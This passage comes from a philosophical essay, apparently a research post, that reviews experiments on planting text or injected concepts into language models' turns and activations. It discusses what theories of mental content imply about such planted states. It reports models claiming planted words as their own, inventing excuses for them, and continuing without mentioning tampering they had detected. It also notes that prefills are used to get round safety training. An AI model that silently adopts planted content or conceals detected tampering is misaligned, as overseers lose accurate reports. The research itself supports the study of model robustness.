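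Closer imitation made planted text almost undetectable to Opus 4.5. When the researchers gave the model five of its own ordinary replies to imitate while it wrote the planted text, its detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. By contrast, it detected 93% of planted texts rewritten in pirate dialect.

The low rates partly reflect how the researchers asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, it detected 95% of plants in its reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance. Without prompting, models almost never mention a plant. In a separate test, 14 models continued conversations in which the researchers had replaced one assistant turn, and fewer than 1% of each model's replies referred to tampering. One conversation about a Holocaust denier contained a stray passage about LangChain, a software tool.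 Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked about it, but when asked to carry on, it continued without mentioning the passage.

Higher stakes increased resistance without improving detection. Wang and colleagues also planted answers to moral questions and endorsements of statements about seeking power. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on planted and genuine text, fell from 67% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It often took the planted answer for its own mistake. After a planted answer that it was wrong to wake a niece for school, the model reversed the verdict and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

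### Success, stray formatting and odd words

Models sometimes seem to recognise planted text because of clues that have little to do with who wrote it. For closed models, Wang and colleagues could plant reasoning only as visible text with a marker in front of it. Opus 4.5 rarely shows such a marker when answering casual questions, and it cited an unusual structure of this kind in 97% of its explanations of how it had detected planted reasoning. The 34% in the table therefore partly reflects how the experiment presented the text.

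Stray formatting caused a similar problem in longer conversations. The researchers' software had added hidden tags to some assistant messages when it reloaded them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags shifted its attributions by 24 percentage points on one set of chats.

Some models were also more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had ended well, although success does not show who did the work. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a session in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fixed a bug, and claimed the work with the words "I remember the whole thinking process." *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by some of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), had described the ability to recognise planted text as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets.

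Models may notice only that a text is odd. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the written reasoning they gave back to four open models. Even when warned that this might have happened, the models were only slightly better than chance at telling which reasoning had changed. They did about as well with another model's reasoning as with their own, so knowledge of their own habits didn't seem to help. When told that there had been a change, they could often find an inserted irrelevant step, but almost never a missing or paraphrased one.

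In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), a program replaced each "the" that a model wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", before the model continued. All 19 models tested assigned lower probability, on average, to the tokens after a swap than to those in an undisturbed answer. But the models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. Some described the inserted word as their own joke or mistake. After the program inserted "Rowboat", one model apologised and said that it had meant to write "That's all!"

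A text full of misplaced scarves would be hard for any reader to continue, so the rise in surprise doesn't show that the models recognised that the text had been tampered with. The invented excuses are more informative, because in them the models took responsibility for words they hadn't chosen, as Opus 4.5 did with its planted moral verdict.

### The label on the text

If models claim words they didn't choose, they may be relying on the label that marks whose turn it is. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested this by placing the same message, which the tested model needn't have written, in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the developer's instructions. Asked who wrote it, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was anywhere else.

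Li and colleagues tested 25 open models and found that 13 had activations that clearly set the assistant's message apart. Seven of those 13 also identified the message as their own when asked, and no model without this internal distinction did so. The researchers then edited the distinction in six models. Giving the assistant's message the values of a user's message made the models stop identifying it as their own. The reverse edit made them more likely to identify a user's message as their own, though the size of the effect varied widely.

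The mark affects more than answers about authorship. In a guessing game, the writer of a message claimed to have chosen the secret number. A model should let the user guess if it wrote the message itself, and should guess if the user wrote it. In the models that could play the game properly, editing the mark could change which role they took, although nobody had asked them who wrote the message.

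Labels also affect whether a model challenges a claim. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked it to check its work. In other trials, they repeated the step in a user's message, a tool result or a block of stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the wrong step when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of arithmetic trials when the step also appeared in the memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside labels clearly raised the rate of explicit rejection, and the largest increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

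The role label doesn't account for the whole increase, because repeating a claim also draws attention to it. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the increase to the label and part to setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. The models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so the results show that they tend not to challenge the assistant's words openly, even when they correct the mistake in their own answer.

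The label matters more in the file-total case than the preference experiments might suggest. Opus 4.5 could return to its preference for wildflowers, but a model has no similar default to return to when the planted text is a file total. Almost any assistant might also write "I checked the file; the total is 412." If that sentence has the assistant's label and follows a suitable tool result, nothing about it indicates that it was planted.

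### What recognition means for the theories

None of these researchers set out to test a theory of content, so what follows applies the theories to their results.

A current-role functionalist can say that badly matched planted text plays a different role from the start, because it leaves the model less sure of what comes next and more likely to change its mind. When Opus 4.5 reads a planted sentence in favour of lawns and then chooses wildflowers, the sentence never played the role of a preference for lawns. The functionalist therefore needn't accept that every sentence in the assistant's turn becomes one of the model's attitudes.

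But this difference in functional role comes from the words and the role label, whoever put them there. A functionalist can therefore accept that a claim plays different roles in the assistant's reasoning and in a user's message, but must still treat versions A and B alike.

Defenders of etiological theories can point out that models track, to some extent, who wrote the text in their context, and that this affects what they do. It would be odd to call history irrelevant to such a system. But the experiments suggest that this tracking is crude. Models rely on the text's label, its style, its fit with a plan and even whether the work succeeded, and each of these can mislead them about who wrote it.

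A state can represent where text came from even if it relies on clues, just as a frog's signal can represent insects despite false alarms. On a teleosemantic theory, the internal mark could mean "I wrote this" if training had selected it for tracking what the model itself had written. The mark would then be false in version B. But the training that made OLMo-3 more confident on its own text didn't reward it for distinguishing that text from anyone else's, so the extra confidence may be a by-product, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. The mark that Li and colleagues found follows the assistant's label, so "this is the assistant's turn" describes it better than "I wrote this". This fits the earlier suggestion that the planted sentence might represent only that this speaker checked the file.

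Even a reliable record of origin wouldn't show that origin determines content. A cashier can learn to spot forged banknotes, but a note is a forgery because of where it came from, whether or not anyone can tell. Likewise, a model's failure to notice anything in version B is no objection to Davidson. Swampman can't tell that he is a copy either, and Davidson's argument doesn't require him to.

The cache experiment separates the two questions clearly. Suppose Llama chooses to write about sushi, and the researchers overwrite the cache entries for the user's words after it has finished. Llama then says that someone else began the answer, although the answer's origin and the activations stored for it haven't changed. Functionalists and teleosemanticists can agree that if those activations were about sushi beforehand, they still are.

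## Experiments that plant an intention by editing activations

In version D of the file-total case, the transcript stays the same and a researcher changes the stored activations. Several groups have made such edits with concept injection, which adds one idea, such as bread, to a model's activations. Lindsey (2026) used it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to make a model claim it had meant to say a word that someone else had put in its reply.

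### How a concept is injected

For each token, every layer of a model takes in a list of numbers, adds to those numbers and passes them on. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Pushing the numbers in that direction makes the model more likely to talk about the concept.

To find the direction for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the numbers at one layer, just before the reply began. Lindsey then did the same for 100 other words and subtracted their average:

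v = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common and leaves roughly what is special to bread. To inject the concept, the researcher adds the result to the numbers for some other token at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the token's original list and α sets the strength. Later layers compute their keys and values from h′, so the change enters the cache. If α is too small, the model may show no sign of the edit. If it is too large, the model's replies stop following the conversation. A strong injection of "vegetables" produced the reply "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

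Lindsey warns that a direction may carry meanings besides the intended one. This direction comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may carry both the topic and a readiness to talk about it. That makes it a good candidate for a planted intention.

### The "bread" experiment

Lindsey asked a model to read a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and immediately name the word it thought of. Lindsey then filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next user message, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically called it an accident.

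Lindsey then added the direction for the planted word to the activations for the sentence before the reply. This made Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to disown the word. In two sample replies, it claimed that it had meant the word and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it then acknowledged that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it. Lindsey did not count this reply as disowning the word, so the replies not counted as disowning include some half-hearted acceptances.

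The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a planted word, at five injection strengths and a range of layers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. As controls, Lindsey ran trials with no injection and trials that injected the direction for a different random word, in case any disturbance would make the model more likely to accept the planted word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply made it misread the text. Injecting the planted word's direction later, during the user's question, had no similar effect.

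Lindsey compared how much injection reduced the rate at which each model disowned the word, using the layer and strength that produced the largest drop. Lindsey measured the drop from the rate with no injection or with a random word, whichever was lower. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had the largest drops, and many of the other Claude models had smaller ones. Picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate small effects, so the results for the other models deserve less weight.

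Lindsey calls the abilities in these experiments "highly unreliable" and says failure is the norm. Each experiment used only one or a few wordings, and the models' training had not included such edits. The models also differed in many ways besides capability. All of them came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word in its reply with what its earlier activations predicted. This fits the cache-overwriting experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey, in which changing the cache entries for the user's words altered the verdict even after the answer was complete. Where the edit falls in the transcript seems to matter more than when the researcher makes it.

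### Did the model intend to say "bread"?

For a functionalist, an intention has to guide action as well as produce a later report. So we need to know whether the injected state would have led the model to say "bread" if nobody had filled in the reply.

Lindsey ran a similar test with the same sentences, directions and request, but let the model answer freely. Another model then matched its answer to one of ten words, including the injected one, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Lindsey also asked the model to repeat the sentence under the same injection, and counted a pair as a success only if the model did both tasks correctly. Every model did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected state can therefore guide the model's choice of a word.

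However, the two effects depend on different layers. In Opus 4.1, an injection about two thirds of the way through the model worked best for choosing the word, but it didn't make the model accept a planted word. The best layer for acceptance was slightly past halfway. A functionalist would want one edit, at one layer and strength, to produce both effects for the same sentence. An edit that affected only the later report would be more like a forged record of an intention than an intention.

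In the copying task, the model could repeat the sentence without mentioning bread, so the injected state didn't produce the word in every task. Similarly, a person with bread on their mind will say "bread" when asked what they are thinking about, but can still read a sentence aloud without mentioning it. A functionalist could therefore describe the injected state more modestly, as a thought of bread that leads to an intention to say "bread" only when combined with the user's request.

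Another explanation doesn't involve a plan. Because the injection is on the sentence, it might make the sentence seem connected with bread. The model could then accept "bread" as a sensible answer without consulting anything it had planned to say. The copying check rules out the possibility that the model misread the words, but not that the injection changed what the model associates with them.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, give stronger evidence that a planted state can guide action. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, they looked for states that form before an action, allow different ways of carrying it out and last until it is finished. They gave an open Qwen coding model lists of small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found that the outputs of 122 attention heads, parts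 of a layer that fetch information from earlier tokens, encoded the next task. Three tokens before the code for a task began, these outputs already yielded a correct description of it about 90% of the time.

They then copied the outputs from one program into another written in a different programming language. The model carried out at least part of the copied task in up to 96% of cases, using code suited to the new language. Since the code was different, the planted state did more than make particular tokens more likely.

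The state is less like a human intention in how it lasts. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the task description and the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. When they changed, halfway through a task, what the attention heads read from the description, the model switched to another task. This rereading could also help an injection last, because an edited entry stays in the cache for later steps to read.

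Even if the injected state in the "bread" experiment was an intention, it did not cause the word. Lindsey typed "bread" and would have done so whatever the activations were. Suppose a woman is about to ring a doorbell when a friend shoves her hand onto it. She intended to ring the bell but didn't ring it intentionally. Similarly, the model might be right that it had "bread" in mind but wrong that this was why the word appeared. The functionalist can settle whether it had "bread" in mind by studying the state, but why the word appeared depends on the word's history.

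### What a model can tell about an injection

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 said yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of coherent replies, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama 3.1 405B showed a similar gap. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the content, its mistakes should have been related to the injected concept, but they weren't. Lederman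 and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual and then guess what it is.

They also tested what happens when the injection stops before the reply begins. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. So some of the correct answers came from the continuing injection, which pushes a model to talk about the concept anyway. A functionalist would find it harder to credit those answers to the model itself.

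The reports of detection should also be read with some caution because injection can make a model say yes too often. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and it agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are not small, although Qwen said yes more often to the real question about detection.

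Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closest to version D. They injected a concept while an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it, so its only trace was in the cache. By default, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how earlier activations can influence later ones, along with the summary of Lindsey's paper, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one.

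The model holds a good deal more information about the injection than the low default figure suggests. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read off the model's leaning at each layer and found that, after an injection, "yes" became much more likely in later layers, then less likely just before the output. The model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the best prompt, it was almost always right about "programming" and right 89% of the time about "death", but it never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that these results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

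The results also depend heavily on the prompt. The document that helped the smaller Qwen model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. The smaller Qwen model did about as well when the researchers wrongly told it in the prompt that they had changed its weights, so it apparently can't identify what kind of edit they made.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a similar confusion in *Can LLMs Introspect?* In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Two open models that could detect injections often mistook the prompt for an injection. The models still couldn't tell the two apart when they were offered "manipulated prompt" as an answer. They may therefore be responding to anything unusual.

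Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how this response works in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They studied features, which are patterns of activity that tend to occur with particular kinds of text. Some features push the model to answer "No" by default. A very large number of others respond to different disturbances, and together they suppress the "No" features. When the researchers returned the "No" features to their normal levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on mostly different parts of the model, in later layers.

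Macar and colleagues also found that a version of Gemma trained only to predict text reported detecting an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish trials with an injection from those without first appeared with preference tuning, which did not reward the model for detecting injections. A teleosemanticist therefore has little reason to say that the mechanism represents "someone has edited my activations". It more plausibly represents "something here doesn't fit", if it has content at all, since, as Singh and colleagues point out, a state can vary with another state without being about it.

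In the "bread" experiment, injecting the matching concept did more to make the model accept the planted word than injecting an unrelated one. Both injections are unusual, so a general sense that something is unusual can't explain the difference. The model's judgement depended on the content of the injected state, even though models are often bad at naming that content.

### Who made the state and who reads it

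The "bread" experiment is difficult for a teleosemanticist because it involves more than one mechanism. Normally, one part of the model's computation processes the sentence and forms a plan to say a certain word. Other parts use the plan to choose the word or to check later whether the reply matched it. In the experiment, Lindsey supplied the state, and the model's own computation only used it. The conclusions below apply Neander's and Millikan's theories to concept injection, which neither of them was writing about.

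On a theory like Neander's, what produces a state matters to its content, and the model did not produce the injected state in response to the sentence. The result also isn't much like a state the model would normally produce, because Lindsey took a direction from the end of one request and added it to every token of an unrelated sentence. The added part may therefore have no function, and so no content. If it were close enough to a normal plan to count as one, it would be a plan that arose by mistake, like a toad's prey detector firing with nothing there.

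On a theory like Millikan's, a state's content depends instead on its consumer, which here could be the later check. Suppose training shaped this check to catch words that the model had not planned. Lindsey thinks this would be useful, because people use prefills to get round a model's safety training. Accepting "bread" is then correct only if the assistant had been going to say "bread", so the state represents that it had been going to say it. As with the functionalist's question, the state is true if the injection would have made the model say "bread", and false if the injection affects only the check.

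The mechanism that chooses the word would instead use the state as an instruction to say "bread", which the model can carry out or fail to carry out but which can't be true or false. So theories that define a state's content by the mechanism that reads it can disagree about the content of an injected state, depending on which mechanism is used. The finding that the two effects depend on different layers makes this a practical problem.

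The disagreement between producer-based and consumer-based theories depends on the kind of edit:

| Edit | If content depends on what makes the state | If content depends on what reads the state |
|---|---|---|
| A state copied whole from another run, as in the programming experiment | Probably has content, because the model made the original | Has content, because the model already uses such states |
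| A concept direction added to a different state, as in the "bread" experiment | Probably adds no content, because the model did not make the mixture | Has content, if the model uses the mixture as it would use a normal plan |
| A random direction | Adds no content | Probably adds no content, because the model has no established use for it |

Lindsey also injected random directions. Strong injections led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but the words it named followed no pattern. This suggests that an edit can disturb a model without conveying any information to it.

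The consumer-based theory explains the "bread" result better, because the effect depends on whether the injected concept matches the planted word. But the theory needs a way to distinguish using a state from merely being affected by it. Strong injections can produce garbled text, which would be an odd reason to credit them with content. A supporter could require the state to work across different requests and at moderate strengths, as the model's own plans do.

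A state can also have content without being an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to Grindrod's use of Millikan, arguing that even if a model's words have meaning on Millikan's theory, this doesn't show that the model has mental states. The injected state could represent what the assistant was going to say without being an intention to say it, just as an entry in a secretary's diary can represent what the boss is going to do.

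The same disagreement arises in version D if the researcher adds a direction for 421 to the activations for the tool result. On a consumer-based theory, the edited activations could again count as falsely representing the total as 421. On a producer-based theory, they could still correctly represent it as 412, with the added direction making the model answer 421 despite having no content of its own.
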